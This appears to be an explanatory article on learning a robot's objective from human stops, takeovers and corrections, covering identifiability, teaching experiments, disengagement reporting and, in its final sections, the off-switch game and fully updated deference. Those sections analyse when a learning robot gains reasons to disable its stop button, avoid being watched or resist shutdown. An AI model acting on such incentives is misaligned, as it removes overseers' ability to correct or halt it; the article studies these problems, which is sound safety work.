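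Restricting the reward function further can remove ambiguity without a second building. If wet floors matter because of where the robot is and not what it does there, the reward depends on the state alone. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the condition under which demonstrations then determine the reward up to a constant: only a constant potential may produce a shaping term that is the same for every action in each state. At a junction where the robot can turn into either of two corridors, the term is the same for both turns only if the corridors have the same potential. Cao and colleagues show that when moves have predictable results, the condition holds if and only if such junctions link all the places in the building, directly or through a chain.

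Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour over a fixed number of steps can also determine an unchanging reward up to a constant, because the expert's choices shift as the deadline approaches. The learner must know the reward for the final state, and the available actions must allow sufficiently varied ways of dividing time among the states.

Varying the robot's behaviour matters as much as varying the buildings. A stop can only involve features along the robot's path, so a robot that always takes the same corridor will learn only about that corridor, however many supervisors it has. Running several different policies under supervision, including some mediocre ones, gives people more to judge.

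Knowing the burden of intervening sets the scale of the inferred objective. Suppose we estimate from the log that the threshold equals the noise and that the gap at a puddle is three times the noise. If someone measures the effort of a takeover as equivalent to a 20-second delay, then keeping the wheels dry is worth a 60-second delay. This estimate is only as accurate as the measurement, which is difficult if the real burden is embarrassment or lost concentration.

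Other kinds of feedback can remove ambiguity that stops and takeovers leave. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources gives strictly more information than either alone if neither source determines everything the other does. They add that most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so feedback from a second building may help more than a second kind of feedback.

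The robot could also choose its own tests. Suppose it gives equal probability to the supervisor disliking water and disliking glass. If it proposes driving past a dry glass wall, a stop will suggest that the supervisor dislikes glass, and a trip without a stop will suggest water. Another trip past a wet glass wall would leave both probabilities at one half. Cao and colleagues cite work by Kareem Amin, Satinder Singh and others showing that demonstrations in suitably chosen environments can identify a state-only reward up to scale and a constant. I know of no equivalent theorem for stops.

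### Teaching with several environments

The July 2026 study by Larian and colleagues compares stops with other feedback most directly. In their setup, which they call machine teaching, a teacher who knows the true reward and makes no errors picks examples for a learner who doesn't know the reward. The table shows how much of the space of possible weights remained in one small grid, and how many layouts the teacher needed when choosing examples from many grids.

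| Feedback | Region left by five random examples | Region left by unlimited examples | Layouts needed, plain grids | Layouts needed, lava grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Smallest | Third smallest | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| Comparisons | In between | Smallest | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| Corrections | In between | Second smallest | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Stops | Largest | Largest | 5.8 | 12.0 |

When feedback is scarce, demonstrations narrow down the objective most, but they never rank two inferior paths against each other. Comparisons can rank any pair, so they narrow it down further once there is enough feedback. Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons leave a smaller region of possible objectives than any of the other three types of feedback, as long as the environment contains at least one ranking that the other type doesn't imply.

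As written, the region in the proof for stops requires halting to be at least as good as continuing at every point on every path. That would rule out any objective under which the robot should finish a delivery, including the true one. The result makes sense if it covers only the stops the supervisor would make. The result also leaves out non-intervention, which would add the opposite inequality wherever the supervisor lets the robot continue, so it probably understates what a watched robot can learn.

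The environment's layout also mattered. Two grids had the same features and the same true weights, but one left a strictly larger region of possible weights than the other, even with ideal feedback. Weights learned in the more informative grid worked in both grids, while weights learned in the other could fail when transferred.

Their teaching method, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), uses this. It repeatedly picks the layout that adds the most new constraints on the weights, until the chosen layouts cover every constraint available in training. It then picks examples within those layouts in the same way. Larian and colleagues tested the learned rewards on ten layouts the teacher had not used. HSCOT reduced the loss of reward to zero in the plain grids and close to zero in the lava grids, for stops as well as the other kinds of feedback. The same number of randomly chosen examples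 left substantial losses in the plain grids and some in the lava grids.

With the right layouts, stops were enough in these simulations to learn a reward that transferred. But an ordinary supervisor doesn't get to choose the layouts, and a robot that doesn't know the true reward can't choose them in the same way.

### Conditions to check

Someone who wants to rely on an inferred objective can check most of the following against the log and the plans for the robot:

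- The candidate objectives include every feature that the supervisor is known to care about.
- For each pair of features, the log contains supervised behaviour in which one varied without the other. With many features, the test is whether the differences in feature totals between the compared paths span as many dimensions as there are features.
- The robot has attempted, while someone was watching, every kind of behaviour that its new policy would use.
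- The log includes situations in which the supervisor had no reason to object, so that needless interventions reveal the threshold relative to the noise.
- Someone has measured the cost of intervening in the same units as the reward, if the robot will trade the inferred objective against anything else.
- If the robot will move to a new setting, the log covers at least two settings that differ in the relevant ways, or there is a good reason to restrict what the reward can depend on.
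- The new setting contains no important feature that was missing from the old ones.

A log that meets these conditions still supports the inferred objective only if the model of the supervisor is right.

### Why a falling intervention rate is not proof

The intervention rate depends on what the robot does where people supervise it. The robot with a large negative weight on water and a positive weight on glass behaves perfectly in the first hospital. Its supervisor there intervenes no more often than with a robot that has learned the true weights, so the intervention rate in that building can't distinguish the two.

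The intervention rate can also fall to zero while the robot does its job badly. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa describe each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Together, these descriptions form a many-sided solid, and the policies with the fewest interventions form one of its faces, edges or corners. A supervisor who stops every departure from a single best policy leaves only that policy, while one who stops only one bad action in one state leaves a huge face, and many of the policies on it may be useless. The paper measures how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in true return between two policies on that face. When this difference is small, avoiding interventions is enough to do the task well.

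They also trained a policy from scratch only to avoid simulated stops, and it succeeded at its task nearly half the time. Fine-tuning it with RIFT, their method for building on a prior policy, barely changed its success rate. The prior policy contained no information beyond the stops, so RIFT had nothing else to build on.

A steady intervention rate does not prove that the robot has failed to learn. With a threshold of 1 and noise of 1, a supervisor intervenes on 16 percent of steps even when the robot does exactly what the supervisor would have done.

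A better test is to put the robot in a layout not in the log and have it follow several scripted routes, good and bad, under supervision. If the inferred objective is right, it should predict on which routes the supervisor will stop the robot, including ones the robot would never choose itself.

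## When people stop a system for other reasons

A supervisor may stop a robot that is doing what they want, because a phone rings, a fire drill starts or a rule bans robots from part of the building. The models described so far treat each of these stops as evidence about the robot's route. The rationality parameter β allows for random slips, but many of these stops are not random. A rule applies in the same place every time, so more data makes the robot more confident in the wrong conclusion.

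| Reason for the stop | Example in the hospital | What the robot may wrongly learn |
|---|---|---|
| A rule | Staff must drive the robot past the operating theatres by hand | That corridor is a bad place to be |
| Convenience or a change of plan | The ward no longer needs the parcel | The route was wrong |
| A mistaken belief | The supervisor expects a skid on a polished floor where the robot would grip | Polished floors are bad |
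| Too little or too much trust | The supervisor stops a robot at its first wobble, or lets an unreliable one carry on | Wobbles are serious, or serious faults are acceptable |
| A late reaction | The supervisor presses stop after the robot has crossed the water | The dry floor beyond the water is bad |
| Inexperience | A new supervisor stops the robot at every doorway for a week | Doorways are bad |

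Late reactions can mislead a robot even when the supervisor has a good reason to stop it. With the two-second delay in Liu and colleagues' study, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second could cross a small puddle before it was stopped and record the stop as happening on dry floor.

### How far one stop should move the robot

Suppose half of all stops have nothing to do with the goal, and these unrelated stops are equally likely under every candidate objective. An unrelated stop should leave the robot's beliefs as they were. If the robot can't tell whether a stop is related to the goal, its new probability for an objective is a weighted average:

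P(after the stop) = (1 − *u*) · P(after a stop about the goal) + *u* · P(before the stop)

Here *u* is the probability that the stop was unrelated to the goal. In the example with two candidate objectives and β = 1, a stop about the goal raises the probability that wet floors matter from 0.5 to 0.89. With *u* = 0.5, the robot should raise it only to 0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.69.

A stop that is certainly about the goal multiplies the odds by 8, while this one multiplies them by about 2.3. It therefore takes three stops like this one to outweigh a single clear stop, and each must have its own cause. If all three come from a single rule about that corridor, the second and third add no further evidence.

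Allowing for unrelated stops also limits how much an accidental stop can mislead the robot. When the supervisor leaned on the button by mistake, a robot that assumed β = 5 gave the true objective a probability of about 1 in 22,000. If it had assumed that half of all stops were unrelated, it would have given the true objective a probability of at least 0.25, however large β was.

The average over the whole log can be the wrong value for *u*, because phone calls come anywhere in the building. If they interrupt the robot on 1 percent of corridor stretches, they could account for half the stops in a week of mostly dry corridors. But they would still be rare at puddles, where the probability that wet floors matter should rise to 0.88 after a single stop.

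### Takeovers required by a rule

Unlike phone calls, rules about when to take over concentrate interventions unrelated to the system's behavior in a few places. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested a planner called DriveIRL on the Las Vegas Strip. DriveIRL scores possible paths with a network they trained through inverse reinforcement learning on more than 500 hours of expert driving. A trained operator took over if the car behaved unsafely, but also in situations the planner wasn't meant to handle, such as construction zones, bus stops and encounters with emergency vehicles.

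On an 11-mile route, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles. The operator overrode it twice for undesired behaviour, and all the other overrides were in mandatory takeover regions. With an added filter that rejected unsafe paths, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and every takeover was mandatory. Overrides for undesired behaviour thus fell from two to none, but the share of distance the operator drove only fell from about 20 percent to 19 percent. That share does not reflect this improvement, though two drives are too few to show that the filter caused it.

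A learner that treated all these takeovers as evidence about the goal would conclude that the operator dislikes bus stops. Driving better there would not reduce takeovers, because the operator takes over however well the car drives. This also makes it possible to detect an unrecorded rule. If the takeover rate at a place stays the same whatever the car's speed or path, the cause is probably the place itself.

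It is easier to mark the regions on a map and ignore the decision to take over there. The operator's driving after the takeover can still serve as a demonstration. Kendall and colleagues' safety drivers did something similar by hand, using the "undo" command after they stopped for other road users.

### California's disengagement reports

Regulators have also struggled to interpret takeovers. Until 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements every year. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined these, for cars with a test driver, as cases where the system detected a failure of the technology or safe operation required the driver to take immediate control. For driverless cars, the definition also included disengagements required for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public. Companies had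 to give the type of road, the cause in plain language, who or what initiated the disengagement, and the miles each car drove autonomously each month.

Under this definition, a driver who took over to go to lunch did not have to report the takeover. But someone had to judge whether each takeover was necessary for safety, without seeing what the car would have done.

The counts also depend on how readily drivers step in, as Knox and colleagues point out. Suppose two companies' cars each make one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, but the second company's drivers also take over nine times over that distance because they feel uneasy. If both companies report every takeover, the second company's cars look ten times worse.

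California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has dropped the disengagement reporting requirement. The department explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones. That is broader than the rule's own definition, so the regulator was inconsistent about what the numbers counted. Manufacturers had opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting and argued for measures more closely tied to safety. The department adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026).

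In place of disengagements, companies must now report any "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". This is a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its share of the driving. It counts only when a test driver takes over in response. Draft wording that the California DMV published earlier in 2026 referred to failures that prevent reliable driving "on a sustained basis", which would seem to exclude a single misjudged gap in traffic. The new rules also require data on collisions and certain braking events.

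The new count should measure reliability better, but it may provide worse evidence about objectives. Suppose a car passes cyclists too closely because its reward function gives too little weight to the gap. A takeover for this reason may not count as a system failure, since the car is working as designed, yet it would show what is wrong with the reward function.

### When the goal was right and the driving was poor

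Even a well-founded intervention may not mean that the driver had the wrong objective. In *Learning from Disengagements*, Hans and Adamy (2025) studied 25 people learning to drive cars remotely in Las Vegas. A safety driver in each car overrode the remote driver when necessary. Hans and Adamy analysed 183 of these interventions from 14,292 kilometres of driving.

| What the remote driver did | Share of interventions |
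|---|---|
| Reacted too late to other road users or obstacles | 37.7% |
| Left the lane | 22.4% |
| Braked too late for a stop sign or traffic light | 19.1% |
| Misjudged a light that was changing to red | 7.7% |
| Other | 13.1% |

The remote drivers announced their intentions aloud, so the researchers often knew what a driver was trying to do. Drivers with less than 200 kilometres of experience accounted for most of the late braking at signs and lights. In 93 percent of these drivers' cases, the driver had noticed the sign or light and called it out, but then failed to brake adequately. They had the right objective but lacked the skill to carry it out.

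A delivery robot may already have the right penalty for water but have weak brakes. If the supervisor stops it as it slides toward a puddle, the stop is evidence that the supervisor wants it to avoid water. But if the robot increases the penalty in response, it will start avoiding corridors it could use safely, and its brakes will still be weak. Before it updates its objective, the robot should check whether it was following its planned path.

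Interventions became much less frequent over a remote driver's first 400 kilometres and then levelled off, although the rules of the road had not changed.

The percentages do not show how often people intervene for unrelated reasons, because Hans and Adamy left out technical failures and other road users' mistakes and included only cases in which the safety driver was right to take over. Even in those cases, they could not tell whether each mistake would have led to danger without the intervention.

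### People are stricter with better robots

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that people stepped in earlier with a good robot than with a poor one. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought people would trust the good robot more. Sixty participants each supervised a robot arm as it tried to place 64 shapes in matching holes. Left alone, the arm would have succeeded 75 percent of the time for half the participants and 25 percent of the time for the rest.

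| | Good robot | Poor robot |
|---|---|---|
| Placements that would have succeeded but were corrected | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Placements that would have failed but were not corrected | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Path remaining at the correction, when the arm moved directly | 14% | 5% |
| Corrections that were needless | 23% | Under 1% |
| Uncorrected placements that failed | 1% | 26% |

The last two rows are calculated from the first two and the robots' success rates. Even if people treated both robots alike, a larger share of the corrections to the good robot would be needless, because it makes fewer mistakes. But if participants had needlessly corrected only 2 percent of the good robot's successful placements, as they did with the poor robot, that share would have been 6 percent instead of 23.

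The researchers suggest that people expect a lot from a competent robot and intervene at the first sign of trouble, but are more lenient with a poor one. If so, the intervention threshold falls as a robot improves. A learner that assumes a fixed threshold would then infer that small deviations matter more than they used to, when the supervisor has only become less tolerant. A model of intervention timing therefore needs to include the robot's past performance as well as the movement features that Wang and colleagues tested in their later study.

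The 2025 study also advises learners to be more wary of treating the lack of a correction as approval when the robot is competent. It reports that 7.1 percent of uncorrected placements were failures with the good robot, compared with 4.1 percent with the poor one. These figures contradict the study's success and miss rates, which imply about 1 percent for the good robot and 26 percent for the poor one. If those rates are right, the lack of a correction is much better evidence of approval when the robot is good.

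Participants missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, perhaps because they were still learning what to expect. As in the later study, they expected a bonus for success, so the results don't show whether people become complacent after months of watching a reliable robot, when overtrust may be a much bigger problem.

### Recording the reason

The most direct remedy is to ask the supervisor why they intervened. In the example where half of all stops are unrelated, a reliable answer lets the robot raise the probability that wet floors matter to 0.89 after a related stop and leave it at 0.5 after an unrelated one. If the supervisor answers wrongly 10 percent of the time, the two probabilities become 0.85 and 0.54, which is still much better than using 0.69 for every stop.

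Asking the supervisor why they stopped the robot takes time, which they can't spare in an emergency. If the robot asks afterwards, the supervisor may have forgotten the reason or may prefer to give one that makes them look careful. A company that reports to a regulator has a similar incentive to word its explanations favorably.

Hans and Adamy worked out the reasons from video instead. This saves the supervisor work, but someone has to review every intervention, and it is easier for a reviewer to see that a car left its lane than to tell what the safety driver was thinking. Other records can identify some reasons with almost no extra work. A hospital already records when a ward cancels an order or a fire alarm goes off, so it can exclude those stops automatically.

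### Discounting corrections that fit no candidate

Even when no one records the reason for a correction, its form may show that the robot has misunderstood it. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a woman who pushes a robot arm away from her body. The arm has no feature for its distance from people. The push also happens to move the arm closer to the table, so the usual update would teach it to stay close to the table.

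If she had wanted the arm lower, she could simply have pushed it down. The method compares her push with the easiest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β̂ = *k* / [2(‖*u*‖² − ‖*u*\*‖²)]

Here *u* is her push, *u*\* is the easiest push, ‖·‖² measures effort, and *k* is the number of joints the push acts on. Suppose the arm has seven joints and her push took 10 units of effort. If the easiest push would have taken 9.5, β̂ is 7 and she probably meant to change those features. If it would have taken 1, β̂ is about 0.4 and she probably meant something else.

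The robot uses examples of pushes with known purposes to convert β̂ into a probability that the push is relevant, then scales its update accordingly. A push that is certainly relevant gets the full update used by Bajcsy and colleagues in 2017, and one that is certainly irrelevant gets none.

To test the estimate, twelve people each pushed a robot arm carrying a cup to change the cup's height above the table, its distance from them or its angle. The researchers then calculated β̂ as if the robot knew about only some of these features. β̂ was significantly higher when those included the feature the person was trying to correct. Pushes meant to correct a feature the robot didn't know about still noticeably changed the other features, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things nobody intended. In a second study, the arm learned while people corrected it, and the method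 reduced this unintended learning.

The method needs labelled pushes for each feature. It also has a drawback for the woman in the example, who did want the arm to keep its distance. The robot ignores her pushes to avoid learning the wrong lesson, so she will have to keep pushing until someone adds the missing feature. An accidental bump would look much the same to the robot, although it calls for no change.

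*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to full demonstrations and described a more basic limit. A robot with more candidate objectives is more likely to have one that explains a misleading correction fairly well, and it will then treat the remaining mismatch as slight noise. It may need many varied corrections to detect that no single candidate explains them all.

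This method is hard to apply to a stop button, because pressing it takes the same effort whatever the reason. If the supervisor stops the robot to answer the phone just as it reaches a puddle, "wet floors matter" explains the stop perfectly. In a dry, empty corridor, the stop is equally unlikely under both candidates, so the ordinary Bayesian update already leaves their probabilities unchanged, as it should.

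Poorly explained stops can still be a warning. With β = 1, both candidates predict a stop on 12 percent of dry stretches. If the supervisor stops the robot on 40 out of 100, the model is missing something, but the count alone isn't enough to tell whether the cause is a feature of the corridor or frequent phone calls.

### Modelling the supervisor's beliefs

Stops caused by mistaken beliefs are harder to filter out because the supervisor acts deliberately and for a sensible reason. Suppose a supervisor cares only about speed, so crossing a polished floor is worth +2. They wrongly believe the robot has a 50 percent chance of skidding, which would subtract 8. They therefore value continuing at −2, and with β = 1 they press stop with probability 0.88.

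The robot correctly predicts that it won't skid. If its other candidate objective assigns crossing polished floors a value of −3, the supervisor's stop will lead it to raise that candidate's probability from 0.5 to 0.89. If the robot took the supervisor's fear of skidding into account, it would raise the probability only to 0.53.

To do this, the robot has to find out what the supervisor believes. In 2018, Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in *Where Do You Think You’re Going?*, proposed a method with two stages. It assumes Boltzmann choice, with Q-values of the form

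*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ*V*(*s*′)]

and *V*(*s*′) is the value of the next state. The average E is over the next states the person expects, which may differ from those that actually follow. In the first stage, the person performs tasks with known rewards, and the system finds the beliefs that best explain their actions. In the second, it keeps those beliefs fixed and infers the unknown reward in a new task.

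The first stage needs more than one training task. With only one, a belief that every action leads straight to the goal would explain anything the person did. Several tasks with different goals rule out that belief.

In a simulated gridworld, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the rewards of people with false beliefs, while the two-stage method recovered them accurately. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues relate this to theoretical work by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann on how hard it is to infer both a person's rationality and their rewards from behaviour.

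They also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. When software replaced each of their actions with one that had the effect they seemed to expect, they landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. This is good evidence that the software had learned something about their beliefs, but the experiment did not use those beliefs to infer anyone's reward.

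The method requires training tasks with known rewards, an accurate model of how the world works, and a supervisor whose beliefs stay the same. A hospital could create such a task by asking supervisors to stop the robot as late as they safely can before a line of tape. Someone who always stops it several metres early may be overestimating its braking distance, and the robot could allow for this when that person stops it near a puddle.

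However, a robot that can attribute stops to the supervisor's false beliefs can also dismiss justified stops. The supervisor may expect a skid because they have just seen a cleaner wax the floor. In that case the robot's model of the world is wrong, and the robot would be trying to correct a true belief.

### Supervisors who are still learning

A supervisor's beliefs also change with experience. Suppose a new supervisor stops the robot at a puddle, restarts it, watches it cross safely, and lets it cross the next one. With β = 1, a learner that assumes fixed behaviour combines the stop with the non-intervention and estimates a 0.30 probability that wet floors matter. But the order of events suggests instead that the supervisor was worried about skidding and no longer is.

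Giles and Chan studied this in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020), using simulated people who revise their estimates of each action's value after every attempt. In their simplest example, a person chooses between two actions, each of which yields an apple or a banana. If both fruits are equally likely whichever action the person takes, we can't tell from an expert's choices which fruit they prefer, but a beginner who gets a banana and repeats the action probably likes bananas.

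A beginner's behaviour can even reveal differences that an expert's hides. Giles and Chan constructed four reward functions that differed only by potential shaping, so a simulated expert's demonstrations gave no information about which was correct. When the demonstrator was still learning and chose fairly reliably (β = 5), the system became almost certain of the correct one over 500 attempts.

To gain this information, the system has to know that the person is learning. One simulation used a five-by-five grid with 25 possible reward functions, each with a starting probability of 4 percent. After 181 attempts by a simulated beginner, a system that assumed fixed behaviour had raised the probability of the true reward function only slightly above 4 percent. A system that assumed an expert was learning did about as badly.

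The details of the learning model mattered less. The simulated beginners had a setting between 0 and 1 that controlled how directly later rewards affected their estimates of earlier actions. When the true setting was 0.5, the system gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20 percent, whichever value from 0 to 0.8 it assumed.

Giles and Chan used only simulated people who gave full demonstrations, and they told the system the correct β. To apply the idea to stops, a hospital would need to record who was supervising and what they had already seen the robot do. It would be easier to give new supervisors a practice period and discard the stops they make during it. The simulations support this, because wrongly assuming fixed behaviour did the most harm in a beginner's earliest attempts. But supervisors may need more practice whenever the robot learns something new, because they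 will have learned to expect its old behaviour.

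## How a system that learns from stops comes to treat them

The way a robot responds to its supervisor can change as it learns from stops. A robot that treats a stop as evidence about what the supervisor wants benefits from being stopped, because the stop prevents a mistake. But if it treats stops as penalties, it benefits from anything that makes them rarer, including careful driving and routes out of the supervisor's sight.

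### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied the first case with a game that has a single decision. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human, U, it doesn't know. The human knows U but can't write it down for the robot, and the robot's goal is to do what is best for the human. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the off switch. This is worth U.
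- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. If the human allows it, the result is worth U, and if the human presses the switch, it is worth 0.

A rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise, so waiting yields whichever of U and 0 is larger. Before the human decides, waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], where E averages over the robot's beliefs about U. Without the human, the robot can only choose the option that looks better on average, which is worth max(E[U], 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so its average is at least as large as either average:

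E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that U could be positive and could be negative.

Suppose the delivery robot is in front of a puddle and estimates that crossing is worth +2 with probability 0.7 and −3 with probability 0.3. Crossing at once is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5. Waiting for the supervisor to decide is worth 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4, because the supervisor would prevent the bad crossings. Driving on slowly with a working stop button also counts as waiting, because it leaves the decision to the supervisor.

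This argument holds only if the stop depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off at random, the robot could never do better by exposing itself to lightning than by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same is true if the robot models the human as a random part of its surroundings. The robot must also be uncertain about U. If it knows that U is 2, a perfect supervisor adds nothing, and a supervisor who might press the switch by mistake gives it a reason to disable the switch. A robot that treats its programmed reward function as definitive is in this position.

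### Supervisors who make mistakes

If the supervisor makes the wrong choice at rate *e*, whether the crossing is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.7 × (1 − *e*) × 2 − 0.3 × *e* × 3 = 1.4 − 2.3*e*

This falls below the 0.5 from acting at once when *e* exceeds about 0.39, so the supervisor can be wrong more than a third of the time and still be worth waiting for.

The two kinds of mistake matter differently, however. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give the human separate error rates for good and bad actions. Let *f* be the chance that the supervisor needlessly stops a good crossing and *m* the chance that they miss a bad one. Waiting is then worth 1.4(1 − *f*) − 0.9*m*, which beats acting at once if

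0.9(1 − *m*) > 1.4*f*

The left side is the harm the supervisor prevents, and the right side is the value lost to needless stops. A supervisor who never stops the robot needlessly is worth waiting for even if they miss 99 percent of bad crossings, but one who stops more than 64 percent of the good crossings is not, even if they catch every bad one. So stops made for phone calls or out of inexperience both mislead the robot about its objective and weaken its reason to accept stops at all.

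Wängberg and colleagues model a mistaken human as a rational player whose utility function has, with some probability, the opposite sign. This lets them use standard game theory and any distribution of beliefs, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated the effect of mistakes only for normally distributed beliefs and Boltzmann choice. It is an odd way to model a person, though, because someone who leans on a button by accident isn't trying to make things worse.

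With Boltzmann choice, mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. If the supervisor has a rationality parameter of 1, waiting at the puddle is worth 1.19. At 0.2 it is worth 0.52, barely more than acting at once. For a robot whose belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the general advantage of waiting:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π(U) is the chance that the human allows an action worth U, and its slope π′(U) is how strongly the human's decision responds to a small change in value. A correction is any decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random. The first term offsets this loss to the extent that the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions follow U.

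The advantage disappears in their example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler would press a big red stop button for all sorts of reasons, so it would be irresponsible to offer one.

### How learning removes the reason to wait

The robot has a reason to wait because it is uncertain, and every stop or non-intervention reduces that uncertainty. The next table shows what happens at the puddle as the robot's confidence changes.

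| Probability that crossing is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect supervisor | Error rate above which waiting no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1.5 | 0.6 | 22% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 1.95 | 1.98 | 1.5% |

In the first row, the robot's alternative to waiting is switching itself off. Once the robot is 99 percent sure that crossing is good, it is no longer worth waiting for a supervisor who gets one decision in 50 wrong.

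The robot can reach that point after a single uninterrupted crossing. Suppose it starts with a 0.7 probability that crossing is good and assumes an attentive supervisor with β = 1. If the supervisor lets it cross one puddle, that probability rises to 0.98. At the next identical puddle, acting at once is worth 1.89 and waiting is worth 1.72, because this supervisor needlessly stops 12 percent of good crossings. If the robot can bypass the stop button, doing so is now the better option.

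Some robots are certain of the human's objective from the start because they learn only a single estimate of it. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the human first sends the robot a list of choices between pairs of options, from which the robot estimates the human's utility function. The robot then acts, does nothing or defers. The human is boundedly rational and can't reliably tell apart two options of similar value. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, a robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Robots that kept a probability distribution sometimes did, and how roughly they approximated the distribution made little difference. Many methods for learning from interventions also produce a single estimate, so a system that used such an estimate to decide whether to accept a stop would have the same problem.

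Benavoli and colleagues describe every failure to defer as disabling the off switch. That is too strong for a robot that drives on without asking but whose off switch still works. Their result does show, however, which robots would gain from disabling the switch.

They also consider options that the supervisor can't rank. Crossing the puddle may save a minute but leave wet tracks outside a ward, and a supervisor who cares about both speed and cleanliness may not be able to say which option is better. In one version of the model, the human then accepts either option, and waiting has two possible values, each reduced by a small penalty for the indecision. A cautious robot waits only if the lower value is at least as good as the best it could do alone, while a more permissive robot uses the higher value. Under both rules, a robot with no uncertainty never defers when the human can't rank the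 options.

If the robot has to stop and call the supervisor, the delay can also reduce the payoff. A reduction of more than 0.9 removes the whole advantage of waiting at the puddle. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when sending messages reduces the payoff, a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. A stop button is better in this respect than a request for approval, because it doesn't reduce the payoff when nobody presses it.

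### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the robot can learn about U only from the off switch. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, a wiki entry on AI alignment, turns this into a general objection. A robot that is uncertain about its objective does better to hand over than to guess, but better still to learn the objective and then carry on itself. Suppose that after a stop the robot gives equal probability to "wet floors matter" and "keep the corridor clear". The best compromise route is worth 1 under either objective. Handing the delivery to the supervisor, who knows which objective is right but drives slowly, is worth 2, so the robot should accept the stop. But if it could avoid being stopped, watch the supervisor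 for a while to find out which objective is right, and then drive the ideal route itself, the result would be worth 3.

According to Arbital, a sufficiently capable system would also predict that it will eventually want to act without interference, which gives it a reason to avoid being shut down today. Making its uncertainty about the objective impossible to resolve doesn't help either. If the system can't learn anything from the supervisor about which objective is right, it has no reason to defer to them, and it maximises the average over its candidate objectives.

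This can happen to an ordinary robot, such as the one in the first hospital, with the glass walls. It may never learn whether its supervisor dislikes water or glass, but the two always occur together there, so it knows exactly which routes the supervisor would approve. Waiting helps only if U could be either positive or negative for the action being considered. A robot can therefore be very unsure of its objective and still have nothing to gain from a stop.

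One reply is that a system that has learned the right objective no longer needs to be stopped. The Arbital entry accepts this but doubts that anyone knows how to choose a prior that would lead a very capable system to the right objective. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the entry as part of a dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The post illustrates the worry with an AI that is unsure which colour of paperclips people would like but has no doubt that it should fill the universe with them.

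The objection is weaker for a delivery robot, because wards move, staff change their minds and new kinds of spill appear. Its designers can keep it uncertain by letting its beliefs widen again when things change. If they treat the objective as fixed, the puddle example suggests that within a day the robot could have no reason left to wait.

### A wrong prior or a wrong model of the supervisor

Ryan Carey argued in 2018 that a robot with a mistaken prior or a mistaken model of people can lose its incentive to accept a shutdown. In the simplest case, the prior leaves something out. If none of the robot's candidate objectives involves water, it may value every crossing at +2. It then sees no bad crossings for the supervisor to prevent, so waiting is worse than acting at once if the supervisor ever makes a mistake.

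A wrong model of the supervisor's attention does similar damage. In the puddle example, the robot decided after one uninterrupted crossing that the supervisor was no longer worth waiting for. If the supervisor was watching only half the time, that crossing should have raised the probability from 0.7 to just 0.81. Provided the robot makes sure it has the supervisor's attention at the next puddle, waiting is then worth 1.39 and acting at once is worth 1.04, so the same robot with the right model would wait.

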